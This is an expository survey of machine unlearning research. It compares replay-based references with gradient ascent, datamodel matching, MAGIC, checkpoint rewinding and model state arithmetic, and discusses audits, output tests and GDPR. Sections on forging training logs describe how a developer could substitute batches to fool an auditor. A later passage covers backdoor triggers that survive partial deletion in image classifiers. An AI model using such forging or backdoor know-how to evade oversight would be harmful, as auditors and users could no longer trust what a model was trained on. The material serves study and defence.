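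In the toy model, the histories 4, 10, 8 and 8, 4, 10 contain the same numbers, and both end at w = 7. Replay without the 10 ends at 5 for the first history and at 4 for the second. A local method that receives only the 7 and the 10 has the same information in both cases, so it cannot return the right answer for both. Replay gets both right because it uses the recorded order.

### Four positions for the same stage

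The experiments avoid the problem of separate references. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five language models in four stages: instruction following, facts about TOFU's invented authors, mathematics, and refusal of unsafe requests. The first three always came in that order, and the refusal stage came first, second, third or last. The researchers then tried to delete the whole refusal stage, as a stand-in for any data someone might want removed.

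Skipping that stage leaves the same three stages in the same order in all four histories. The program also restarted the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule at each stage. With the same seeds, replay therefore produces the same model for every history, and an ideal unlearning method would turn all four trained models into that model.

The next table gives the forget score after one epoch of gradient ascent. The forget score is the fall in the average log-probability of 21 refusal phrases.

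| Position of the refusal stage | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 13B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.89 | 14.85 | 0.48 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
| Second | 5.34 | 7.20 | 0.33 | 10.08 | 1.37 |
| Third | 6.35 | 8.22 | 0.62 | 8.14 | 2.70 |
| Last | 0.18 | 2.92 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.86 |

The scores are comparable only within a column, because unlearning used a smaller learning rate for the two largest models. In every column, ascent removed the least when the refusal stage came last, and for Qwen2.5 14B refusals even became more likely. NPO and SimNPO mostly showed the same pattern, which Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. They mention one exception among the fifteen combinations of model and method, but their table contains two, both with SimNPO on a Qwen model.

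The side effects also depended on the order. Under gradient ascent, the change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by 24 percentage points between orders for Llama 2 13B and by 28 for Qwen2.5 14B. Nearly all of these results come from one seed. The researchers repeated the experiment with four seeds only for Qwen2.5 1.5B, where results varied little between seeds at first but more as unlearning continued.

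The three-stage reference model was not trained, so the experiment shows that the four results cannot all be close to it, but not which is closest. Low forget scores for the last position might be partly correct, because the starting models differed and the right amount of change may have differed too.

A smaller experiment varied the training order more thoroughly. Researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on three answers to each of 40 unsafe prompts: two differently worded compliant answers, U and C, and a refusal, R. They trained on each kind of answer in a separate stage and, after each of the six possible orders, used gradient ascent to delete U. Only U became less likely in four of the orders, but C also became less likely in the two that started with U.

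These six histories have two replay targets, because removing U leaves either R then C or C then R. Each target belongs to three histories, and the one that began with U behaved differently from the other two. Gradient ascent therefore gave different results for histories with the same target. Yu and colleagues describe the fall in C as deeper and more desirable forgetting. Judged against replay, the fall may be a fault, because the replayed model would still have trained on C.

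Yu and colleagues exclude from their claim methods that use the retain set, prepare for deletion during training, or have formal guarantees that assume more access to the model or data. Their theorem covers only gradient ascent, and their evidence about NPO and SimNPO is experimental. They conclude more broadly that a method can have at most two of three properties: equivalence to retraining, independence from the training history, and the use of forget-set gradients alone. Replay is equivalent to retraining, but it depends on the training history and doesn't use forget-set gradients alone.

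### Predicting what the reference would do

Knowing the reference model's outputs would solve the missing targets problem. Georgiev and colleagues first tested this idealised case, which they call Oracle Matching. They fine-tuned the original model to reproduce the outputs of a model retrained without the forget set, using the deleted examples and a small sample of retained ones. On image classifiers, this came close to retraining, as measured by KLoM, and took less than 5% of the computation. A retained sample of about 4% of the dataset was enough. Partial retraining needed more than 60% of the computation to do as well on the forget set.

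A linear regression with 400 parameters and 100 examples helps to explain why an unlearning method must use the deleted examples. After five examples were deleted, less than 0.01% of the required parameter change lay in directions that affected the model's outputs on the retained examples, so matching the right outputs on those examples alone achieved almost nothing. Descent-ascent made quick progress at first because it also used the deleted examples, but it had no target outputs for them and eventually diverged.

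Datamodel Matching predicts what the retrained model would output, then fine-tunes the current model towards those predictions. It uses a datamodel, which estimates the contribution β_i(x) of each training example i to the model's output on an input x. The predicted output is the current output minus the sum of β_i(x) over the deleted examples. For instance, if the current model's output on a picture is a margin of 6, and the two deleted examples contributed 1.5 and 0.5, the target is 4.

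Georgiev and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on Living-17, a part of ImageNet. Its KLoM scores were close to those of full retraining and better than those of every earlier gradient-based method they tried. Several of those earlier methods often did worse than leaving the model unchanged. The new method's largest remaining errors were on a minority of retained pictures. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning undid some of the original model's overfitting on those pictures.

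The reported computation covers only the fine-tuning. To estimate the datamodels, Georgiev and colleagues trained between 1,000 and 40,000 models on random parts of the data and fitted a regression to the results. Even if each of these models took half as long to train as the original, training 1,000 of them would take as much computation as 500 full retrainings. They argue that the developer does this once and can then serve many requests. However, they tested only single requests and expect that the datamodels would need recalibrating after enough deletions.

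Another estimator, TRAK, took about a thousandth of the computation. Its predictions were worse, but the unlearning method that used them still beat the earlier ones. Keeping only each example's effect on itself, a different shortcut, worked for random forget sets but failed for coherent ones, where similar examples reinforce one another.

These datamodels predict the average result of retraining with many seeds. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) try to predict one particular rerun, with the same starting values and batches. They multiply each training example's gradient by a weight wherever the run uses that example. Setting every weight to 1 gives the original run, and setting an example's weight to 0 removes it but keeps its position in the batch. With summed gradients, setting the deleted examples' weights to 0 therefore defines the same model as slot-preserving replay.

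MAGIC calculates how fast an output would change if each example's weight moved slightly away from 1, and extends this rate in a straight line down to 0. In the toy history 2, 10, 4, the final w is 2.5 + 2.25v when the 10 has weight v. This is linear in v, so the prediction is exact. If the history is the 10 used twice, the final w is 10v − 2.5v². At v = 1, w is 7.5 and the slope is 5, so the straight line predicts 2.5 at v = 0, but the true value is 0.

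On real networks the predictions were much better than those of earlier methods. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data and compared the predicted losses with the losses from actual reruns. The average rank correlation was 0.96 for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, against 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma 2B, a language model trained to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions work only if small changes in the weights have correspondingly small effects, and Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training programs must first be modified to meet this condition. Because the reported tests removed random subsets, they also don't show how well the method would handle a coherent forget set, such as all the writings of one person.

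To obtain the rates, MAGIC works backwards through the whole training run using REPLAY, an algorithm that, despite its name, does not skip any data. *GUILD* (2026), a paper on collecting data for imitation learning, explains that REPLAY needs only a few saved checkpoints rather than one per step. But each backward pass takes about as much computation as training and covers only one output. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of passes by measuring combinations of outputs and approximately reconstructing the individual ones, and tests this on CIFAR-10 and a 92-million-parameter language model.

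Counterfactual replay is the better choice for a single deletion request, because one run gives the complete model and all its outputs. MAGIC is more useful for comparing many possible deletions by their effect on a few outputs, because one backward pass covers every possible forget set.

### Rewinding to a state that used the deleted data

Counterfactual replay must start from a checkpoint saved before any deleted data was used. When that data is scattered through training, this usually means starting near the beginning. *Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) instead uses a checkpoint that already depends on the deleted data. The method trains the model for T steps and saves its state K steps before the end. After a deletion request, it loads that state, takes K steps on the retain set, and adds Gaussian noise to every parameter to hide the remaining influence.

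Their theory assumes that each step uses the whole dataset, so every checkpoint after the start has used the forget set. The required standard deviation of the noise is

σ = (2mG · h(K) / (Lnε)) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

h(K) = ((1 + ηLn/(n − m))^{T−K} − 1) · (1 + ηL)^K

Here m of the n examples are to be deleted, G is the largest possible gradient of a single example, and L limits how quickly gradients change as the parameters move. The first factor of h(K) bounds the gap between the original run and retraining after the T − K steps before the checkpoint. The second bounds how much the later steps could amplify that gap. Rewinding further shortens the period in which the deleted data make the runs diverge. At K = T the gap is zero, and the method becomes full retraining without noise.

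Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Descend or Rewind?*, extend the guarantee to training on random minibatches. The proof imagines the unlearning run and the retraining run choosing the same batches wherever possible, so that chance differences between batches do not add to the gap. If the program also keeps the parameters within a bounded region, the average gap is at most proportional to one of these expressions:

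| Loss | Gap after rewinding K steps |
|---|---|
| General, including neural networks | (1 + ηL)^T − (1 + ηL)^K |
| Convex | T − K |
| Strongly convex, with curvature at least μ | γ^K − γ^T, where γ = √(1 − ημ) |

The benefit of rewinding depends heavily on the kind of loss. The following table shows the noise required for a run of 1,000 steps with ηL = 0.01 and, in the strongly convex case, ημ = 0.005. Each figure is a share of the noise that the same bound requires without rewinding.

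| Steps repeated | General | Convex | Strongly convex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99% | 50% | 22% |
| 900 | 63% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 990 | 9.5% | 1% | 0.2% |

For general losses, the bound must allow for every later step amplifying the gap. Repeating half the run then reduces the noise by less than 1%, and reducing it to a tenth requires repeating almost all of the run. For strongly convex losses, later steps shrink the gap, so the number of steps that must be repeated to reach a given noise level stays bounded however long the original run was.

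The minibatch version has another drawback. It bounds the gap only on average, so covering unlucky runs requires multiplying the noise by 1/δ, which is 100 when δ = 0.01. The guarantee also compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has received the same noise, so with enough noise the two would be indistinguishable because both would be useless.

In *Rewind-to-Delete*, Mu and Klabjan set the noise according to ε in some tests on hospital records, but used a small fixed amount (σ = 0.01) when comparing a wider range of methods. In one such comparison, they trained a classifier on photographs of 100 celebrities and deleted every picture of a few of them. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random picture from one class above a random picture from the other.

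| Model | Deleted people | Retained pictures | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.984 |
| Retrained, no noise | 0.946 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| Rewound by 7–10% | 0.924 | 0.961 | 0.948 |
| Rewound by 36–37% | 0.927 | 0.968 | 0.953 |
| Rewound by 74% | 0.900 | 0.971 | 0.953 |
| Fine-tuned on the retain set | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.985 |

The paper treats a larger drop in performance on the deleted people as better unlearning, which favours rewinding. But the rewound models performed worse than the retrained model not only on those people but also on the retained and test pictures, so some of the drop looks like general damage, perhaps from the noise. Adding the same noise to the retrained model would have made the comparison fairer. Fine-tuning from the final model had the opposite fault, leaving performance on the deleted people almost unchanged.

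*Descend or Rewind?* compares the models' parameters directly. On hospital records, rewinding moved the model away from the original and towards the retrained one, while continuing from the final model moved it away from both. On celebrity photographs, rewinding moved the model away from the original but not noticeably closer to the retrained one. This last result is weak evidence when minibatches are random, because two retrained models could be just as far from each other.

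A developer who saved no checkpoints can sometimes calculate one by working backwards from the final model. If a step has moved the toy model to 4.75 using the number 4, the previous value was 2 × 4.75 − 4 = 5.5. Mu and Klabjan reverse full-batch training by solving an optimisation problem for each step back, provided the learning rate is below 1/L. In the toy model, an error in the final value doubles with each step back, so rewinding many steps this way requires great precision.

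### Subtracting a direction learned at an earlier checkpoint

Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, use a clean checkpoint without replaying the training that followed it. Their method, Model State Arithmetic (MSA), fine-tunes the checkpoint θ_0 on the forget set alone, which gives θ_1. It then subtracts a multiple of the resulting change from the final model θ_D:

θ_unlearn = θ_D − α(θ_1 − θ_0)

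A second term can add back a change learned from a sample of the retain set. In the toy history 2, 10, 4, the change to subtract is the 4.5 that the 10 added to w. Subtracting all of it removes too much, as before, but subtracting half of it (α = 0.5) gives the replayed value of 2.5, because the 4 had halved the effect of the 10. In a neural network, later training changes the effect in ways that a single number cannot capture.

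Rezaei and colleagues tested MSA on OLMo-2-7B, a language model with many published checkpoints. They fine-tuned the final base model, trained on about four trillion tokens, on three unlearning benchmarks and calculated the forget direction at five earlier points in training. On TOFU, they deleted a tenth of the authors and asked GPT-4o which of several candidate answers each output most resembled. "Forgotten" is the share of deleted questions for which GPT-4o did not choose the true answer. "Recovered" is the share for which it chose the retrained model's answer. "Retained" is the share of the other questions for which it chose either the true answer or the retrained model's. RESTOR measures how well a model recovers correct knowledge after training on false statements about well-known people and things.

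| Model | Forgotten | Recovered | Retained | RESTOR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.94 | 37.6% |
| MSA, checkpoint at 500 billion tokens | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 45.7% |
| MSA, 2,207 billion | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 46.2% |
| MSA, 3,691 billion | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 47.3% |
| MSA, 3,859 billion | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 47.6% |
| MSA, last checkpoint | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 47.8% |
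| NPO | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 34.7% |
| Direction from the final model | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 38.5% |
| Trained without the deleted data | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 49.8% |

On TOFU, checkpoints from a few hundred billion tokens before the end worked about as well as the last one, but using the earliest lost much more of the retained knowledge. On RESTOR, the last checkpoint recovered 84% of the lost accuracy and the earliest still recovered 66%. Calculating the direction from the final model did much worse on both, which supports the idea that a checkpoint from before the model trained on the deleted data gives a cleaner estimate of that data's effect.

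MSA recovered the retrained model's answer for at most 45% of the deleted questions. The paper's table shows this score as 100% because it reports results relative to the best method tested. The retrained model's own score of 0.99 comes from comparing its answers with themselves, so it isn't a fair ceiling either. For questions about fictional people, a second retrained model might invent different answers and score far lower. Without such a model, it is unclear how much of the gap is due to flaws in MSA.

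In the third benchmark, MUSE-Books, a model must forget four books. The privacy leakage score is 0 for the retrained model, negative when traces of membership remain, and positive when a method has overcorrected.

| Model | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | −100 |
| MSA, 500 billion tokens | 56.4 |
| MSA, 2,207 billion | 74.1 |
| MSA, 3,691 billion | 27.6 |
| MSA, 3,859 billion | 23.5 |
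| MSA, last checkpoint | 14.7 |
| NPO | −99.9 |
| Descent-ascent (GradDiff) | −9.5 |

MSA overcorrected at every checkpoint, though less at the later ones. Descent-ascent came closest to 0, but it scored only 0.45 on answering questions about the retained books, compared with 0.65 for MSA from the last checkpoint and 0.67 for the retrained model.

In all three benchmarks, the deleted data appeared only in the final round of training, so none of the checkpoints in these tables had been trained on it. Replaying from the last checkpoint would mean repeating that round without the deleted data, which is how the researchers produced their reference models. MSA would save far more computation if the deleted data came early in a long run, but Rezaei and colleagues leave tests of that case to future work.

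## What agreement with the reference does and does not show

Developers compare a model with its reference to conclude, for example, that the deleted data no longer affect the model, or that the model can't do something it used to do. These conclusions also depend on other assumptions, some of which can be false even when the model matches the reference perfectly.

### From matching parameters to removed data

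Suppose a developer shows an auditor the final parameters together with a training log, and the deleted record appears nowhere in the log. The argument for removal is:

1. From each saved state and the batch listed next to it, the auditor can recompute the following state, up to rounding error.
2. Only training on the listed batches could have produced these states.
3. No listed batch contains the record.
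4. So the model never trained on the record.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) rejects premise 2 because different batches can produce the same update. If the toy model trains on batches of two, each step moves w halfway towards the batch's average. The batches (10, 4) and (8, 6) both average 7, so either one moves w to the same place. A developer who trained on (10, 4) and also has an 8 and a 6 can write (8, 6) in the log instead. This substitution, which the paper calls forging, lets the log pass the audit without any retraining.

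They tried the forgery on LeNet-5, a small network trained on MNIST's 60,000 images of handwritten digits. For each step that used the record, their program draws many random batches from the other data and calculates the update each would have caused. It keeps the batch whose update comes closest to the next recorded state. If training used the record ten times and the program tries 100 batches per step, the forgery takes 1,000 gradient calculations. With batches of 1,000 images, the recomputed parameters were about 10⁻⁶ away from the recorded ones. When the program could draw on only 1,000 of the images, the error was still below 10⁻⁴.

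Large batches make forging easier because average gradients vary less than the gradients of single examples. If single-example gradients have total variance σ², the average gradient of b random examples lies more than t from the overall mean with probability at most σ²/(bt²). With σ² = 1, b = 1,000 and t = 0.1, this bound is 10%, so two random batches have average gradients within 0.2 of each other at least 81% of the time.

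Researchers first proposed such logs as a way to prove who had trained a model. A thief with only the final parameters would have to invent the entire log, but the model's owner already has a genuine one and needs to change only the entries that involve the record.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer cannot use the parameters or the log to prove a deletion, and that the only auditable claim a developer can make is that they followed a particular procedure. They also conclude that closeness to a retrained model is a faulty definition of unlearning, because training with the record and training without it can produce the same parameters.

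That second conclusion doesn't hold for a reference defined by replay. If w starts at 0, training on (10, 4) moves it to 3.5. Slot-preserving replay that keeps the old batch size as the denominator moves it to 1. Another history without the 10 also leads to 3.5, but the replay target is still 1 because it comes from the recorded history with only the 10 removed. Thudi and colleagues extend their argument to distributions of models by letting the owner choose how often to sample each batch, which a definition with a fixed sampling rule would not allow. Forging therefore undermines the evidence for unlearning more than the definition of it.

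### How good the forgeries are

A forged log works only if the auditor mistakes its errors for rounding error. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured how far apart honest recomputations are. The figures below, for a LeNet network on MNIST, give the distance between the recorded and recomputed parameters after one step.

| Honest recomputation | Largest error |
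|---|---|
| Same GPU | 10⁻⁸ |
| Different GPU | 10⁻⁷ |
| Same GPU, deterministic mode | 0 |
| Different GPU, deterministic mode | 10⁻⁶ |
| bfloat16, a 16-bit number format | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |

They then ran the known forging attacks. Replacing every example in a batch gave errors at least 10,000 times as large as the honest ones with ordinary 32-bit numbers, and 100 times as large with bfloat16. For LeNet, this implies errors of 10⁻⁴ or more, well above the 10⁻⁶ that Thudi and colleagues reported. Differences in batch size and stage of training may explain part of the gap.

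Replacing a single example in a large batch is easier. In batches of 100 with bfloat16, the forged step's error was sometimes no larger than an honest step's. The attack worked best on examples that the model already predicted well, because their small gradients contribute little to the step. But the forger has to replace every use of the record, including those early in training, when its gradient is usually large.

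Suliman and colleagues conclude that an informed auditor would detect the existing attacks, though choosing the tolerance is hard. An auditor who sees errors of 10⁻⁸ on their own GPU and sets the tolerance there would reject an honest developer who had trained deterministically on a different GPU. If the auditor raises the tolerance to 10⁻⁶ to avoid this, forgeries as close as those of Thudi and colleagues might pass.

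If the tolerance is zero, a forger needs a replacement batch with exactly the same gradient. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions that prove a step unforgeable, which an auditor can check on a saved state. The conditions held at every state the researchers sampled. In a talk on the paper, Baluta proposed using the test in court when artists and AI companies disagree about what a model was trained on. Suliman and colleagues object that the proof covers only the known attacks, which take their replacements from the existing dataset.

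Their own analysis allows invented examples. For fully connected classifiers, they prove that two different single examples never give the same gradient. For a batch of b examples with d input numbers each, and a first hidden layer of d₁ units, infinitely many other batches give the same gradient whenever

db > d₁(d + b)

MNIST images have 784 pixels, so with 100 hidden units this holds for batches of 115 or more. However, the invented images contain arbitrary real numbers, whereas genuine ones have whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find valid images that work, and conjecture that none exists.

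Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, estimate how rare suitable examples are. Under mild conditions, the volume of the set of points whose gradient lies within ε of a target shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where r counts the directions in which the gradient hardly changes. With d = 10 and r = 2, making the tolerance ten times stricter shrinks this bound by a factor of 10,000. They infer that forged examples would be unusual enough for statistical tests to expose. This is reassuring about forgers who invent data, but less so about those who search among real batches, as Thudi and colleagues did with ordinary digits, because a long search may succeed even when a random draw rarely would.

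### What a logged replay adds

A replayable run removes much of the forger's freedom because the developer fixes the order of events in a plan before training. After a deletion request, the only permitted change is to replace the 10 with a dummy. An auditor who has held a hash of the plan since before training can detect that a log with (8, 6) in that position doesn't match it. In deterministic mode, on the same kind of machine as the original run, the replay also has only one correct result, so the auditor can set the tolerance to zero.

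An auditor whose hardware differs from the trainer's needs further help. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, the trainer supplies extra information that lets the auditor remove the effects of the hardware. Arithmetic that gives identical bits on AMD and Nvidia GPUs, as in the CertiSum system, would serve the same purpose.

The auditor still has to trust the developer on several points. The plan lists identifiers, so it can't rule out that the developer stored the same letter under a second identifier. The starting checkpoint may already depend on the deleted data through training that the plan doesn't cover. And if the auditor gets involved only after the deletion request, the plan may be forged. Replaying the original run exactly would be good evidence that the plan is genuine, but this is possible only while the deleted text still exists.

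Cryptography can replace some of this trust. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data. It aims to make these proofs resist two published forging attacks, one that searches random batches and one that replaces each deleted example with its nearest neighbour in the same class. Thudi and colleagues warn that verified computation isn't enough by itself. It shows which data a computation used, but the developer could find a forged batch first and then run a verifiable computation on it. They therefore also want controls on where the training data came from.

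### From matching outputs to removed data

Outsiders often can't see a model's parameters, so they compare its outputs with the reference's. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, prove that no test of outputs can support the conclusion that a model's internal layers have lost the deleted data. People who draw this conclusion from matching outputs reason that any remaining influence of the data would change some output.

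Their construction starts with any model g that passes the test, such as the retrained model. Let h_g(x) be the features in its last hidden layer and h_f(x) those of the original model, which trained on the deleted data. They place the two sets of features side by side and give the original ones zero weight:

output(x) = V_g · h_g(x) + 0 · h_f(x) + b_g

This combined model gives the same output as g on every input, so the two score the same on accuracy, attacks that query the model, and distance from the retrained model's outputs. But anyone with the combined model's parameters can fit a new final layer to h_f(x) and recover whatever such a layer could have recovered from the original model.

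Nobody is likely to build such a model by accident. If two models agree on every input, people who can only send queries learn the same things from both. The result therefore doesn't weaken output tests as evidence of what a chatbot's users could extract, although real tests cover only a sample of inputs. The result matters when the developer publishes the parameters, someone steals them, or the model will be trained further.

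A much simpler case arises in practice when a method deletes a classifier's output for one class, which reduces accuracy on that class to zero but leaves every hidden layer unchanged. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared 14 methods, including this one, for making small networks forget the digit 3 in MNIST and one class of Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. Almost every method reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0.6% or less, so the output test could not rank them.

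The hidden layers of the unlearned models were compared with those of five models retrained without the class. Deleting the output left all the original information in place. Gradient methods left the class easier to relearn than it was for the retrained models, while methods that project out certain directions removed more information than retraining would. None of the approximate methods fell within the range of the retrained models on every measure. One projection worked at the layer it edited, where a linear test explained only 1.4% of the variance, but the same test explained 46% one layer later.

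Comparing hidden layers with those of several retrained models is a stricter test, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues call a small difference a diagnostic for the chosen measurements and don't claim that it rules out other differences. Within a restricted class of models, outputs can be enough to identify the model. For example, a linear layer on d known features is determined by its outputs on d inputs whose feature vectors are linearly independent.

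### Deletions that a test cannot see

Output tests can also miss deletions that did happen. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained 502 models on two datasets. Some were retrained with one example left out, so the deletion had certainly happened. Their test missed many of these deletions at the false-alarm rate they allowed. For 7.8% of the examples in one comparison, the test detected the deletion only after they gave it more of the model's internal features. The models hadn't changed, so the earlier misses were due to the test.

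In a synthetic task, Luo and colleagues trained a model on all 256 pairs of 16 colours and 16 shapes, then retrained it without each pair in turn. Removing either the red circle or the red triangle lowers the share of red objects from 6.25% to 5.88%, so that share can't show which of the two was removed. They considered a deletion covered if a test detected it at least 90% of the time and raised a false alarm at most 5% of the time under any other deletion. Using the same 1,020 samples from each model, tests that counted pairs covered all 256 deletions, while tests that counted colours and shapes separately covered none.

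Their theorem gives a minimum for the number of measurements. Suppose a test must tell n single deletions apart, and each of its scores is a weighted sum of the same r independent measurements. Let ρ be the largest response that a score may have to the wrong deletion, as a share of its response to the right one. Then

r ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²)

For 256 deletions, a test that never responds to the wrong one needs at least 256 measurements. Allowing responses to wrong deletions of up to 10% lowers the minimum to 73, and allowing up to 25% lowers it to 16. If the allowed response is fixed at any level below 50%, the number of measurements must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of deletions. These limits apply only to linear scores, and meeting them doesn't guarantee that a test works.

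Requests to delete several examples are harder to test, because the test must also distinguish complete deletion from partial deletion. Suppose someone asks for examples 1 and 2 to be deleted, and the measurements after deleting both lie halfway between those after deleting 1 and 3 and those after deleting 2 and 3. Any linear score for the full deletion is then the average of the scores for the two partial deletions, so it can't be high for the full deletion and low for both partial ones. In the study's 16-pair task, Luo and colleagues required a score's response to a wrong deletion to be at most 25% of its response to the right one. All 120 possible two-example requests met this limit when the comparisons involved only unrelated deletions, but none met it when the comparisons included partial deletions.

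They also used the pair counts to test 20 configurations, including the unchanged original model and retraining, on every single-pair request. Retraining covered all of them. The best approximate method covered 98% of requests with 16 pairs, 29% with 64 and 17% with 256. Five approximate settings covered all 256, but only after 800 updates, as many as the original training took. A method that agrees with the reference on a benchmark's forget sets may therefore fail on other requests, even in a task this simple.

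*Deletion You Can Check* (2026) guards against unreliable tests by first trying them on exact deletions, using language models fine-tuned on known records. The audit accepts a test for whether a record was in the training data only if the test does no better than chance on a model retrained without that record. The audit then measures how much losses change when nothing is deleted, and judges each unlearned model on membership, changes aimed at the deleted records, and general usefulness together. One ready-made comparison set, BookMIA, was unsuitable because its labels concern the base model's original training data, while the deletion concerned fine-tuning data. The evaluator retrains models to validate the audit, not for every deletion request. The paper concedes that an evaluator who lacks the resources to retrain even a representative set of models can't offer equally strong evidence.

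### From removed data to missing knowledge

Even if the deletion is exact, we can conclude that the model no longer contains the information in the deleted data only if those data were its sole source. Often they were not, and the retain set may contain other copies, though that is not the only reason.

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses a score by Vitaly Feldman that measures how much a prediction depends on its own training example. The score is the probability that a model trained with the example predicts its label, minus that probability for a model trained without it. For an ordinary photograph of a cat, the probabilities might be 98% and 95%, a score of 0.03. If someone had labelled the cat a chair, they might be 90% and 1%, a score of 0.89. Exact deletion therefore hardly changes the prediction for the ordinary photograph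 but changes it a good deal for the mislabelled one.

One proposal is to call the removal of particular examples' influence "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. Suppose the dataset contains many circles and few stars, and the forget set contains two of the circles and one star. After untraining, the model still recognises the deleted circles because it learned from the remaining ones, but it no longer recognises the deleted star. For unlearning, the reference is a model trained on D \ S_full, where D is the dataset and S_full is the set of all examples in D of the concept or behaviour. This is the reference even if the developer has found only some of those examples. The two goals coincide if the forget set contains all of them.

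Yoon, Jun and No make almost the same distinction in *Position*, but they reserve the word "unlearning" for the removal of specified training data. Replay can produce the reference under either definition, provided someone lists the events to skip. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to list every example of a behaviour.

An incomplete list of data to delete can make the reference useless for the developer's purpose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied backdoors, in which an attacker adds a hidden trigger to some training pictures and gives them false labels so that the trigger later controls the model's answer. They marked 1% of CIFAR-10 in this way and assumed that the defender had found a tenth of the marked pictures. Retraining without those pictures removed exactly the data on the list, but the attack still worked 76–100% of the time, depending on the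 trigger, because the model learned the trigger from the marked pictures that remained. Editing one layer reduced the attack's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%.

By the defender's standard, the edited model was much better than the reference, but the trigger survived in earlier layers. After an edit to the last layer, one training step on 120 clean and 8 marked pictures restored the attack to 76–100%, while a model that had never seen the trigger stayed at 1–2% after the same step. Finding the remaining marked pictures and then retraining worked better than the edit for two of the three triggers.

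The case for behavioural goals is even stronger for hazardous knowledge. A developer who doesn't want a model to help make weapons cares about the help it gives, regardless of which documents the ability came from. If a model retrained without the most dangerous papers can still work out the same instructions from general chemistry, unlearning that matches that model has failed to remove the ability. Behavioural methods also work when no training records exist, and evaluators can measure the ability directly. The WMDP benchmark, for example, scores models on questions about biological, chemical and cyber security hazards.

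Yoon and colleagues accept that such goals matter, but point out that someone has to choose the boundary. A rule against helping with bombs might cover only step-by-step instructions or also a good deal of ordinary chemistry. A model told to forget that Paris is the capital of France might or might not still be allowed to say that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital. These are policy questions, which retraining cannot settle. They also criticize the evidence used to show forgetting, because a model that refuses every question in a test gets a perfect score even if paraphrasing the questions, a little fine-tuning or compressing the parameters brings the answers back.

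They also describe a case in which behavioural tests are too lenient for data deletion. Suppose a developer trains a model on someone else's worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission and must later remove them. The model might refuse to solve those problems but still use the reasoning skill it learned from the solutions. By the retraining standard, it may keep the skill only if a model trained without the solutions would also have it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues on the difference between hiding and removing information. The title of a 2025 position paper by Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues gives the general warning, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*.

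A model's refusal to answer is therefore not a substitute for deleting a person's letters. An exact replay without the letters also doesn't show that the model is safe, because the model may still need further training to refuse dangerous requests. A developer who needs both deletion and safety should test for each.

### What a regulator could conclude from a replay

A developer's word that it replayed training without the deleted data is not enough, even if the replay was perfect. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* points out that even retraining from scratch can't demonstrate unlearning to an outside observer, because the observer can't tell from the new model how it was made. Thudi and colleagues expect that ordinary users would lack the resources to verify training themselves, and suggest that a regulator those users trust could do it for them.

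Suppose the regulator has held a hash of the plan since before training, has checked the starting checkpoint, and repeats the whole replay. If the resulting parameters have the same hash as those in the deployed product, the regulator can conclude that the recorded program produces the deployed parameters when it skips the listed events. This is a strong finding about the procedure, and it doesn't require choosing test questions or a tolerance. The regulator would still have to investigate whether the list contained every use of the person's data, by examining the data store and the history of any base model.

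Checking only part of the replay gives much weaker evidence. A dishonest developer could replay honestly for a while and then switch back to the states of the old run, so that only one step fails to follow from the one before. Abdullah X's further training of Pythia 160M took 1,266 steps. In a run of that length, an inspector who recomputes 100 steps chosen at random has about an 8% chance of finding the switch. To detect it reliably, the inspector would need to recompute every step or require a cryptographic proof that covers all of them.

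The finding also doesn't mean that the person's privacy is safe. A copy of the old model can reveal deleted data to someone who compares it with the new one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured this leak using exact deletions from small, deliberately overfitted models. An attacker with only the new model did no better than chance at identifying the deleted records. An attacker with both models had an AUC of 0.953 for deletions of 250 records and 0.9998 for single deletions, where 1 is perfect. A regulator might therefore ask what happened to copies of the old model, which the developer can't recall if it published the parameters.

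Agreement with the reference doesn't settle whether the developer has complied with the law. *Deletion You Can Check* notes that Article 17 of the GDPR doesn't define how to test a trained model for the remaining influence of erased data, and *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* says that researchers and regulators still have to agree on criteria for demonstrating a deletion. Until they do, a verified replay is evidence of what the developer did, but a regulator or court would have to decide whether that was enough.
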